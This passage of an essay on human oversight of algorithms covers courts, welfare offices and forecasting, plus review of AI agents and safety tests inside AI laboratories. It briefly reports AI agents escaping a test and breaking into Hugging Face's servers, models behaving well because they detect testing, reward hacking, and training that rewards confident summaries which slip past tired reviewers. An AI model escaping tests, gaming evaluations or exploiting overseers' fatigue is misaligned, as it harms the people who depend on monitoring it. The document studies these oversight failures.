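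The evidence about reviewers is also more mixed than Green's conclusion suggests. Call workers in Allegheny County were less likely to follow risk scores when a software fault had made them wrong, and about a tenth of the bail judges in Angelova's study beat the algorithm. It is safer to say that reviewers often fail than that they cannot do the job.

*The Human Oversight Fallacy*, a position paper on the AI Act, accepts that current rules rest on doubtful assumptions about human judgment but still calls oversight a necessary safeguard. Some errors appear only in individual cases. For example, a public hearing before launch would probably not have revealed that the child-welfare tool would count a father who was in jail. But Green's proposal would allow human review where an agency can show that it works, so the two positions are fairly similar. A bigger worry is that agencies could write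 the justifications the proposal requires just for show, as they can with human review.

### What judges and clerks do with the scores

Judges in American courts do not always follow algorithmic recommendations. In 2011, Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail and made release without money bail the default for defendants with low or moderate scores. Judges could depart from the default if they gave a reason. Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, found that bail decisions changed considerably but releases increased only slightly, and that judges gradually returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also rose, so the state did not achieve the hoped-for increase in releases without more crime.

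In earlier research on Kentucky, Albright found that judges were more likely to depart from the lenient default for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar moderate scores. The judges' discretion, which is supposed to protect people from an unfair algorithm, was a source of unequal treatment.

Virginia gave judges risk scores for sentencing. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac found that higher scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones. They found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time. Judges also showed leniency to young defendants, who are more likely to reoffend and so tend to get high scores. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence because they consider young people less culpable. The score leaves out this legitimate aim, so these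 overrides look like errors when measured by predictive accuracy.

For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 23 judges and other court officials in Pennsylvania about a new risk assessment tool for sentencing, and found that judges overwhelmingly ignored it, calling it "useless" and "boring". Pruss attributes this less to distrust of algorithms or fear of automation than to how the courts were organized. Counties had different customs for the reports that judges read before sentencing, the state's sentencing commission had altered the tool after years of opposition, and communication with judges about it was poor.

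From 2014, software in Polish unemployment offices used jobseekers' answers to a questionnaire to assign each person one of three profiles, which determined what help they could get. People in the third profile qualified for very little. Clerks could change the profile, but they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. Explanations at the time included lack of time, fear of trouble with superiors and a belief that the computer was objective. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system's legal basis in 2018, and the government ended the system in 2019.

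The bail judges in Angelova's study overrode their algorithm far more often, probably in part because of their position. A judge is used to making independent decisions and is hard to dismiss, whereas a clerk has a queue of people waiting and a manager who may ask why the computer was wrong. Green has also pointed to workload as a reason oversight fails, saying that reviewers who decide on Gmail bans have many cases and little time, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

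The Polish figure does not measure how many profiles were wrong. A rate below 1% would be reasonable if the software was right more than 99% of the time, but there was no obvious way to check whether someone belonged in the second profile or the third. The figure also omits any cases in which a clerk or jobseeker changed an answer to get a better profile, as loan officers and foster-care workers did with their own systems.

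Reviewers often rely on an algorithm for some cases and ignore it for others. *Sociotechnical Challenges of Machine Learning in Healthcare and Social Welfare* (Reinmund, Kunze and Jirotka, 2026) draws on more than 100 hours of observation and 53 interviews in an English program for preventing falls among older people, and on a review of 22 long-term studies of similar tools. It found that professionals relied on a tool less when they realized it lacked information they could see, such as how a patient looked. They also relied on it inconsistently when it predicted something other than what they had to decide. For instance, child-welfare workers may care most about immediate danger, while the score concerns the long-term risk of another report.

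In another reviewed study, clinicians rarely saw the medical histories that a tool produced, because overworked nurses had no time to print and deliver them. A log of that system would contain few overrides, but only because the output seldom reached the clinicians.

### An experiment with Greek teachers

Agency records rarely show whether reviewers defer to an algorithm because it is an algorithm or because they would defer to any advice. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) separates these two explanations in an experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece.

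Each teacher saw a student's exercise with five answers, each already marked correct or incorrect, and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. In one version the student had four correct answers and deserved an 8, so the suggestion was too harsh. In the other the student had one correct answer and deserved a 2, so it was too lenient. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the suggested grade came from either a colleague or an AI system. Each teacher then gave a grade, and the researchers measured how far it was from the deserved one.

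| Suggested grade | Average remaining error, "colleague" label | Average remaining error, "AI" label |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh by 3 points | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient by 3 points | 1.93 | 1.81 |

Teachers corrected the harsh grade less when they thought it came from AI rather than a colleague. The simple averages differ by 0.20 points. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, such as age, experience and subject, the estimated difference is 0.30 points, or 22% of the error that remained under the colleague label. The lenient grade showed no statistically significant difference between the labels, but that estimate is imprecise, and an effect of similar size in either direction remains possible.

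The suggested grade influenced teachers more than the label saying whether it came from AI or a colleague. Even when the harsh grade was labelled as a colleague's, teachers' grades were still almost 1.4 points off a score they could have worked out by counting the correct answers. A rule that only warned reviewers about AI would not prevent most of this error.

Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the effect to teachers' belief that the AI was competent. But teachers on average rated the AI's ability below a colleague's in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. They also gave these ratings after choosing a grade, so they may have been justifying a choice they had already made.

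The teachers were somewhat reluctant to let AI grade, with an average willingness of −1.03 on a scale from −5 to +5. Several wrote that a teacher has to consider illness, learning difficulties or a student's family. These attitudes might have suggested that they would supervise an AI grader strictly. The effect was clearest among younger, more highly educated and more technologically confident teachers, although the differences between groups are uncertain.

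No real student's grade was at stake, so the teachers had little reason to worry about blame or their jobs. The result is therefore better evidence of automation bias than of any organizational motive. In real grading, teachers might defer more because they are tired and the right answer is less obvious, or they might defer less because they know the student. If benefits officials behave like these teachers, they will be least likely to correct the software when it is unfairly strict, which is the error human review is most often supposed to prevent.

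### What each motive predicts in an agency

The four motives from earlier sections should leave different traces in an agency's records. The predictions below are inferences from the evidence in those sections, and few agencies have tested them.

Officials who want a decision to feel like their own will probably make more changes when they have to sign it or explain it to the person concerned. Many public decisions are a plain yes or no and cannot be adjusted slightly, so these officials are more likely to reword the explanation or add a condition. They will probably make fewer such changes if the software gives reasons they find convincing.

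Fear for their jobs should lead staff to override more outputs after an agency announces cuts or a trial of full automation, particularly where managers can see the overrides. But if a decision needs meaningful human involvement to stay outside the rules on automation, the agency has to employ a reviewer, even one who agrees with every output. This makes the reviewer's job safer, but the job then depends on appearing involved, and the easiest way to appear involved is to change an output.

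Fear of blame should lead staff to override outputs more often in one direction than the other. In a benefits office where auditors look for overpayments and nobody counts wrongful refusals, staff would accept the algorithm's refusals and scrutinize its approvals. A newspaper story about a family left without money could reverse the pattern within weeks, even if the software stayed the same. Child-welfare staff face the same calculation, though the outcome they fear is different. An agency can look for this motive by comparing override rates in each direction before and after a scandal, provided that the mix of cases stays similar.

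Political motives may not show up in individual reviewers' decisions. A minister who wants fewer people to qualify can have the threshold moved or the scoring rules rewritten, which changes the outputs in every office on the same day. A department that studied only its front-line staff would miss this change, which is the most important one. Overrides may rise at first, if staff are following a new instruction that the software doesn't yet reflect, and then fall once headquarters has updated the software, as they did at ICE.

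### Why override rates are a poor test of oversight

An agency that has to prove its reviewers are doing something will be tempted to count how often they change the output. Regulators have partly encouraged this. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes advice that organizations should flag reviewers who routinely agree with an AI system and cannot demonstrate that they have genuinely assessed its outputs. The second condition is essential because a reviewer may routinely agree with a system that is usually right. But counting agreements is easier than checking whether a reviewer has thought about a case.

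Suppose software decides 10,000 benefit claims and gets 500 wrong. The agency expects reviewers to change about 5% of the decisions. Each claim is either approved or refused, so overriding a correct decision replaces it with a wrong one.

| What the reviewer does | Outputs changed | Wrong decisions afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0% | 500 |
| Makes 500 small changes that affect no decision | 5% | 500 |
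| Overrides 500 claims at random | 5% | 950 |
| Overrides exactly the 500 wrong decisions | 5% | 0 |

The last three reviewers all meet the target. The one choosing at random corrects only about 25 errors and creates 475 new ones. The one making small changes neither helps nor harms. They might move a claimant's priority score from 62 to 60 when everyone above 50 gets the same treatment, or reword a sentence in the explanation. Small changes probably appeal most to a busy official, since they take little time and are unlikely to draw complaints.

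Officials might make pointless changes to meet a target for overrides, but this is an inference that none of the studies of courts, unemployment offices or teachers tested. The closest evidence comes from Allegheny County, where staff were under pressure to keep overrides down and some went along with scores they doubted. If staff will accept a score for that reason, they may also change one needlessly when they are expected to override more.

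Green also rejects overrides as proof that oversight works. Even a sincere override shows only that the reviewer disagreed with the algorithm. Many overrides in both the bail study and Weitzner's model made decisions worse.

A very low rate of changes still deserves attention, especially if the software is known to make mistakes. The Polish figure was a good reason to ask what the clerks were doing. But if the ministry had responded by ordering them to change 5% of profiles, it would have lost that warning sign, because clerks could have reached 5% whether or not they thought about each case.

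## Human oversight inside AI laboratories

Staff at AI laboratories supervise systems that their own employer builds, sells and increasingly uses to build the next ones. They can change or approve an AI system's output at five main points:

- Engineers review code that an AI system has written before it goes into the company's software.
- Staff approve or refuse the actions of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in many steps.
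- Graders score a model's answers, and the laboratory trains the model on the scores.
- Safety researchers correct the results of automated tests, for example when software has marked a harmless answer as dangerous.
- Senior staff turn the test results into a verdict on how risky a model is before its release.

Nobody appears to have published an ethnography or staff survey of safety review in an AI laboratory, whereas Waardenburg spent 31 months with the Dutch police. Some figures exist on approvals and supervision, but the idea that the four motives apply to laboratory staff is inferred from other workplaces.

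### Reviewing AI-written code

Claude, Anthropic's AI model, writes over 90% of the company's code, and The Decoder reports that human code review has become the bottleneck. In a typical review, a colleague reads a proposed change, then approves it, asks for revisions or rejects it.

Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied Anthropic's own staff in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*. According to a Korean summary of their report, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), engineers later deleted or undid agent-written code at the same rate as human-written code. This could mean that the agents' code is as good as people's, or that nobody looks closely at either, since people only undo the faults they notice. Each engineer was also making 5.1 times as many changes as in December 2025, so even at a constant rate there would be about five times as many bad changes to find.

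Reviewers under that load may take shortcuts. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research by Dhanorkar and colleagues on experienced developers who supervised coding agents. The developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed code was correct if it passed its automated tests.

A reviewer who wants to look diligent might request trivial changes, such as renaming a variable. Some of these requests are useful, since consistent names help the next person who reads the code. If reviewers made more trivial requests when managers could see their comments, but didn't find more real faults, the desire to look diligent would be the more likely motive. At a company with a backlog of reviews, though, the bigger problem is probably reviewers approving changes to avoid delaying them, because colleagues notice who is holding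 up a change sooner than they notice who missed a fault.

### Approving what agents do

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked users for permission before it ran commands or modified files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval.

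Neither figure measures how carefully people were reading. Most of the commands were probably safe, and people may reject a safe plan because they want something else or want the plan to be more their own.

In a controlled study, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding task without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command that would not actually run. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The table shows how the refusals and blocks overlapped, with the missing figures calculated from Anthropic's totals.

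| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring both approvals would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, although those who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start.

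Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had no projects of their own to protect. The difference was similar in real sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged. Among these, 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of sessions using the automated check. But users chose which mode to work in, and an AI model graded the harm.

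These figures cover customers and paid testers, not laboratory staff. Anthropic's employees now use the automated check by default. In one internal case, it stopped an agent from deleting training jobs running on hundreds of processors.

A company might keep a human sign-off that catches almost nothing because it provides someone to blame, as in Elish's moral crumple zone. Anthropic's decision to drop most of the prompts counts against that explanation in its own case, but the company also had a commercial reason. Customers who adopted the automated check produced about 25% more code changes for review. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. To find out what such a sign-off is for, an investigator could check whether the approver has the time and authority to refuse, and whether managers respond to an accident by asking only who clicked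 "approve" and leaving the procedure unchanged.

### How much supervision the agents need

By August 2026, agents in interactive sessions were working six hours for every hour Anthropic's employees worked. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees have responded with what the researchers call "meta-work", such as monitoring agents and building tools that show what the agents are doing.

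The share of meta-work rose from 10% to 22%, but accounts of the report disagree about what was measured and over what period. Neely (2026), in *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)*, describes it as a share of agent sessions over six months. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026), which relays a Guardian article, describes it as a share of employees' time and compares it with a year earlier.

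If an employee starts ten sessions and uses two to monitor the other eight, 20% of the sessions are meta-work, but the employee may have spent ten minutes or three hours reading the results. Meta-work also includes managing other agents and writing standing instructions for them, so checking outputs accounts for only part of the 22%.

Agents spent about 80% of their interactive session time waiting for a person. Neely points out that an employee who has gone home for the night is a bottleneck by this measure. Hochstein (2026) notes in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the researchers do not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. If managers treat a waiting agent as waste, staff have a reason to approve its requests faster.

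Outside researchers quoted in the Guardian questioned the motives behind the report, which came out when Anthropic was expected to list its shares soon. Anthropic sells agents, so it benefits from showing that they do much of its work, but reporting that its staff cannot read what the agents produce would not obviously help it sell them.

### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the design of current agents wears down the people who oversee them. They build on what Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation. The more a machine does by itself, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when it fails. The Air France pilots who had to fly by hand at high altitude were in this position.

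An AI agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can follow, and interrupts with one routine request after another, so people start approving the requests automatically. Over time they lose both their understanding of what the agent is doing and the skills they would need to judge it. Mitchell and colleagues blame developers for building agents that display their processing in whatever form suits the system, leaving users to make sense of it.

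The testers' decline from 17% to 5% fits the short-term part of this argument. The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is weaker. It includes users' own reports and early research that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model.

Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines by saying that users judge the results a search engine returns, but have to authorize the actions an agent takes. They partly agree with a second objection, that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, but say that users rarely read explanations in detail and may trust a system too much because it provides them.

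Anthropic's study suggests a harder objection, that software may be better than people at routine approvals. Mitchell and colleagues recommend automated checks, but only to supplement human review and only for matters that need no judgment. Anthropic's study tested clearly dangerous commands and did not show that software can judge whether a plausible plan is wise.

### Grading answers used in training

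Laboratories commonly train language models on human feedback. People score or compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers they prefer. A grader's mistake can therefore affect the model's later behavior as well as the record of one answer.

Mitchell and colleagues describe how approvals from tired reviewers could feed back into training in a similar way. As an invented example, suppose an alert reviewer approves 95% of an agent's sound plans and 30% of its flawed ones, while a tired reviewer approves 90% and 85%. Suppose also that a confident summary makes the tired reviewer 8 percentage points more likely to approve any plan. The tired reviewer then approves 93% of flawed plans with such a summary, compared with 90% of sound plans without one. If the developer counts approvals as successes, training will favor the confident summary over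 the sound plan.

Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and do not show that it has affected any particular model. The loop also requires no organizational motive, since a tired person working alone would approve the same plans.

Fear of blame could also distort the grades. If a company checks how often graders agree, a grader who spots an error the others missed may still give the usual score. A laboratory could test for this by giving two groups of graders the same answers and telling only one group that supervisors would review disagreements. Some developers now use AI models as graders, which do not get tired, but someone must still decide what those models should reward.

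### Correcting automated safety tests

Laboratories also use AI models to grade safety tests, and staff sometimes have good reason to change the result. The grader may have misread an answer, or the test may have been broken. A pass may also be misleading if the model behaved well because it detected that it was being tested. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organization, has studied this effect with OpenAI.

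Small corrections can matter when a result is close to a threshold. In the study of flagged Claude Code sessions, the AI grader scored harm from 0 to 10, and 7 was the lowest score that counted as serious. Changing a 7 to a 6 would have removed that session from the total of serious sessions. Nothing suggests that anyone did this, but a team facing a launch date would have more reason to question a 7 than a 6.

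A team that rechecks only reported failures can mislead itself even if every correction is right. Suppose a model misbehaves in 50 of 1,000 test conversations. The grader catches 40 of these and also flags 30 harmless ones, so it reports 70 failures. Staff who recheck only those 70 will correctly clear the 30 false alarms and report 40 failures. They will not find the 10 cases that the grader missed, so their final figure will be too low.

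The relevant records are therefore the tests that staff chose to recheck. If they rechecked failures much more often than passes, and the gap grew as the launch approached, that would be evidence of a political motive, but not proof, because urgent work of every kind usually increases before a launch.

Outsiders are beginning to examine AI laboratories' internal tests. The research organization Transluce describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce's staff will look at how well the evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended).

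### Wording the risk verdict

The last step is to describe the results in words, and a laboratory can change the impression they give without changing a number. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a case from August 2026. In a public report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, read the report's private version. Its central estimate was just below two, and it added that exceeding two overall seemed plausible.

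METR used figures from the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than Anthropic's "less than two". Anthropic had some basis for its wording, because it thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. But readers of the public version could not tell how close the estimate was to two.

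The wording does not reveal a motive. A laboratory might understate the speed of its research to seem safe, or overstate it to impress investors. A month later, Anthropic's chief executive publicly named the acceleration of research as a leading concern. Successive drafts would be better evidence. If a verdict became milder after managers set a launch date, with no new test results in between, the managers were probably fitting it to the launch. We should be equally suspicious if a verdict became harsher just before the company announced a delay.

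### The dismissals at OpenAI

People who report unwelcome results may also worry about their jobs. On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of a July incident in which the company's agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate independently.

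OpenAI said the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, but did not publish the details.

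The researchers gave their account in a letter on October 8 and in separate posts. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR and denied leaking to the press concerns about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model. Korbak said OpenAI had objected orally, not in writing, to the way Korbak communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason for the firing was Wang's access to an executive's email. By Wang's account, the company had granted that access for recruiting, and its IT staff had not completed a request to remove it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

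The public evidence cannot settle this. An employer may have good reasons not to publish a personnel investigation, and a dismissed employee may not know everything the employer found. An independent reviewer with the full file could check whether OpenAI punished similar breaches as severely outside its safety teams.

The dismissals could affect other staff whatever the true reason was. The letter warned that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. It was addressed to three of OpenAI's safety and advisory bodies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). Staff who do not know which conversations with an assessor are allowed may have fewer of them for fear of blame. But the letter's writers are a party to the dispute, so an anonymous staff survey, or a count of written objections before and after October, would be better evidence.

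### What outside assessors may publish

Outside assessors rely on the laboratory for access, though not for promotion. In an earlier account of its external testing, OpenAI said third-party assessments help protect against "self-confirmation". How well they do this depends partly on what the assessors can see and publish.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. It said evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. METR publishes its own conclusions, which Anthropic cannot veto. Anthropic can require narrow redactions because, it says, some information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive.

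The first result appeared on November 5. METR staff had worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, without payment, and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

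Such redactions may protect real secrets, and METR could still publish a conclusion that differed in tone from Anthropic's own. But readers cannot check much of the reasoning. A second outside reviewer who saw both versions could judge whether the missing passages were dangerous, commercially valuable or merely embarrassing.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access. On November 16 the company announced its first agreements, with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz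 (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises OpenAI for its choice of assessors and for inviting them voluntarily, but concludes that the terms fall short of the promise.

The dismissed researchers feared that OpenAI would use their case to end its work with METR or to limit what auditors could see. The work has continued under a new agreement with METR. The access is narrower than promised, but there is no public evidence that the dismissals caused this.

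An assessor may soften its findings to be invited back, or harden them to prove its independence. Comparing several assessors' reports on the same model would help to detect either, as would knowing what each assessor could not examine. Apollo Research says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that its agreement with OpenAI lets it publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Six of its staff are spending four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might prevent a definite answer. If Apollo later reports that it found no such behavior, readers will need to know how much it could check.

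## Rules on when and how outputs may be changed

An organization can let staff change an algorithm's outputs but set rules on when and how they do so. It can require a written reason, forbid certain changes, record the reviewer's judgment before showing the algorithm's output, or combine the two by formula. Researchers have tested all of these rules, mostly on forecasts, and staff can get around most of them.

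### Written reasons

Goodwin tested three small changes to forecasting software in *Improving the voluntary integration of statistical forecasts and judgment* (2000). The experiment used time series that follow a regular pattern except when a foreseeable special event disturbs it. People have good reason to change the software's forecast when such an event is coming, but little reason otherwise. In one version of the software, participants had to record a reason for any change. In another, the software's forecast stood unless they explicitly asked to change it. In the third, they entered the size of their adjustment, such as +50 units, instead of a new forecast.

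Accuracy improved when people had to record a reason for a change or explicitly request one, while entering an adjustment directly was less successful. According to Fildes and Goodwin, recording a reason cut unnecessary and damaging changes from 85% to 35%, and the median error fell from 10.0% to 3.6%.

They suggest that people take more care when they feel accountable, that writing makes them reflect, and that the extra effort discourages changes with doubtful benefits. Participants who only had to make a request, without justifying it, also did better, so a small amount of effort may be enough to prevent some needless changes.

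Requiring reviewers to explain changes in writing should work best against changes made only to show that they looked at the output, because few people would want to give that as their reason. It is probably less effective against political changes, since a sales manager who wants a low forecast can usually find a respectable argument for one. Reviewers who fear that managers might later use their written reasons to blame them may stop making good changes as well as bad ones. In Allegheny County, hotline supervisors had to explain in writing why they overrode a high score, and some staff went along with scores they doubted.

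Results in companies are much less impressive than those in the experiment. Fildes and Goodwin found that many reasons were written in unintelligible shorthand, and that no company had sorted them into categories staff could search. In their survey, forecasters who recorded reasons reported barely larger gains in accuracy than those who didn't (a correlation of 0.09, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). This is weak evidence either way, because the forecasters were judging their own work, and only 3.8% of those who reviewed their changes said the changes had made forecasts worse.

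A lack of readers for the notes may explain the difference. Only 52.8% of the forecasters said they ever reviewed whether changes improved accuracy, and a forecaster who expects nobody to read the notes can enter just "mkt info".

Fildes and colleagues propose that forecasters choose a reason from a standard list. A company could then find out whether its staff usually overestimate the effect of promotions, or whether two people have adjusted a forecast for the same event. But choosing "promotion" from a menu takes one click, so forecasters would put in much less of the effort and reflection that may have made the rule work. Checking a sample of the reasons against the company's own records of promotions would help.

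### Limits on size and direction

A company could also forbid very small changes, which would save time in meetings and stop the smallest changes that staff make just to show they were involved. The evidence for this is mixed. Cancelling the smaller half of the changes at the four British companies did not generally improve accuracy. In the drug company's records, which Fildes and Goodwin analyzed separately, increases of less than 10% had a forecast value added of −10.6%, while decreases of less than 10% had one of +3.4%. A minimum size for increases alone might have helped at that company.

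These calculations assume that staff who can't make a small change will make none. Goodwin, Fildes and colleagues (2011) tested this assumption in *Restrictiveness and guidance in support systems*. Participants received statistical forecasts for products that sometimes had promotions. For one group, the software refused small changes. Another group got advice to change only the forecasts for promotion periods. A control group had neither the ban nor the advice.

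Neither improved accuracy. The ban on small changes reduced unnecessary changes, but it also deterred useful ones and led participants to make changes that were too large. Suppose the software forecasts 600 units and the smallest permitted change is 10%. A manager who expects a promotion to add 30 units must either leave the forecast at 600 or raise it to 660. If the manager is right and sales come to 630, both forecasts are off by 30. The ban also means that a manager who changes a forecast only to show involvement has to make a larger change.

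The advice led to better use of the software, but participants often ignored it. They also found it less acceptable than the ban, which surprised the researchers. Perhaps a ban feels impersonal, while advice implies that anyone who ignores it is making a mistake.

Experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues support capping the size of changes, because people were more willing to use an algorithm if they could modify it even slightly. But in company records, large changes tended to be the most useful. A cap tight enough to restrain an optimistic product manager would also stop a large correction by a colleague who knew that the company had just lost its biggest customer. The company could allow larger changes with a second person's approval, though a busy reviewer may approve them without reading them.

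The strictest proposal is to ban staff from raising forecasts, which did most of the harm to accuracy at the three manufacturers. Fildes and Goodwin calculate that if staff there could only have lowered forecasts, their changes would have reduced the average error by over 20 percentage points instead of 3.6. This figure seems to exaggerate the benefit, because it matches the improvement in only the forecasts that staff lowered (from 46.9% to 26.6%). If staff had kept the software's forecasts instead of raising them, the average error across all the forecasts they changed would have fallen from about 37% to 28%, a gain of about 9 points, which is still far better than 3.6.

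Even so, Fildes and Goodwin consider the ban unrealistic for most companies. Promotions do raise sales, and the manufacturers' increases lowered the median error. The ban would also block only some politically motivated changes. Sales staff who want an easy target could still lower the forecast, while operations staff who want extra stock would need another way to get it.

### Changing the software's number first

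Limits on changes usually compare the final number with the software's number, so staff can evade them by first altering the software's number. Suppose the software forecasts 600 units on its normal settings and the company permits changes of up to 5%. A manager who wants 700 can refit the trend to the last six months of sales, get 670, and then add 30. The recorded change is 4.5%, which is within the limit, but the manager has raised the original forecast by nearly 17%.

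The drug company's staff had the tools to do this until a later system blocked their access to the settings. Blocking access prevents the practice, but it also stops a trained forecaster from correcting a setting that is wrong. Alternatively, the software could save a forecast made with its normal settings before anyone opens the file, and the company could measure every change from that forecast. Staff could still refit the trend, but the record would show an increase of 100 units.

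### Judging before seeing the algorithm's answer

Some organizations make reviewers give their own answer before they see the algorithm's. This is a form of what psychologists call cognitive forcing. It makes reviewers think about the case themselves, which makes rubber-stamping harder. The first answers also show what reviewers would have decided alone, so the organization can count how often they changed their answers after seeing the algorithm's and check whether the changes were improvements. A hospital may also want the rule for legal protection, since participants in the radiology experiment were less likely to blame a radiologist who had looked at the scan both before and after the AI's warning.

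The evaluators who graded teaching applications in Ghana worked this way, and in most of their disagreements with GPT-4 they kept a grade that differed from the model's. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a newer randomized trial that tested the procedure directly, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026. In the trial, 48 physicians classified heart sounds with help from an AI system. As the researchers reduced the system's reliability from 90% to 60%, 50% and then 0%, the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%.

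Judging first did not improve performance. In the final block, the physicians who had judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first.

The AI was wrong every time in that block, so the second group must have rejected at least 65% of its answers. Yet across the trial, only 12.5% of the physicians volunteered that the system had got worse, and only 37.5% said so when asked directly. Many may have treated each wrong answer as an isolated mistake.

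The group that judged first may have scored lower partly because, in the final block, the researchers deliberately mismatched what the physicians heard and saw. This could have led physicians to a wrong first opinion, which the AI's wrong answer then seemed to confirm. The review article *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a similar tendency among clinicians to reject correct AI advice that conflicts with their first impression and accept wrong advice that fits it.

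The trial had only 48 physicians in two groups, so chance may also account for part of the gap. It covered a single diagnostic skill, 38% of the participants were still in training, and real systems rarely fail so abruptly. The researchers call their results initial evidence. The results are a good reason not to rely on this procedure to catch a broken system, but they are weaker evidence of how it works with an AI that makes occasional mistakes.

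Recording first answers also makes every change of mind visible, which may discourage reviewers from switching, as it did with Almog's freelancers. An organization could reduce this pressure by reporting switches only for a whole team. Reviewers in a hurry can easily get around the rule by entering "normal" for every case and then copying the algorithm. Comparing the first answers with the outcomes should reveal this, because such answers would be no better than guesses.

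### Fixed formulas

An organization that has collected two separate estimates can also combine them itself. Blattberg and Hoch (1990) proposed a simple average of the model's forecast and the manager's. If the software forecasts 600 units, the manager forecasts 700 and sales come to 640, the average of 650 misses by only 10, because the two errors partly cancel out. More generally, if the two errors are unrelated and each has a variance of σ², the variance of the average's error is

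¼σ² + ¼σ² = ½σ²

Fildes and Goodwin note that a formula fixed in advance prevents staff from using judgment inconsistently, is easy to disclose and leaves less room for political interference. The forecasters in their survey said that about 18% of their forecasts were averages of this kind. But none of the companies they visited produced independent forecasts, because staff always looked at the software's number before choosing their own. In that case the formula only halves each change:

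½ × software's forecast + ½ × staff's forecast = software's forecast + ½ × staff's change

Halving helps if staff usually change too much and hurts if they change too little. Fildes and colleagues compared it with a formula whose weights come from past data:

final forecast = *a* × software's forecast + *b* × staff's change

For example, if *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.4, an increase from 600 to 700 becomes one from 600 to 640. The researchers used about 80% of the data to estimate separate weights for increases and decreases at each company, then tested the weights on the rest. The table shows the median test errors.

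| Changes | Software alone | Staff's forecast | Change halved | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 21.0% | 21.7% | 18.1% | 18.9% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 19.2% | 18.3% | 16.9% | 18.4% |
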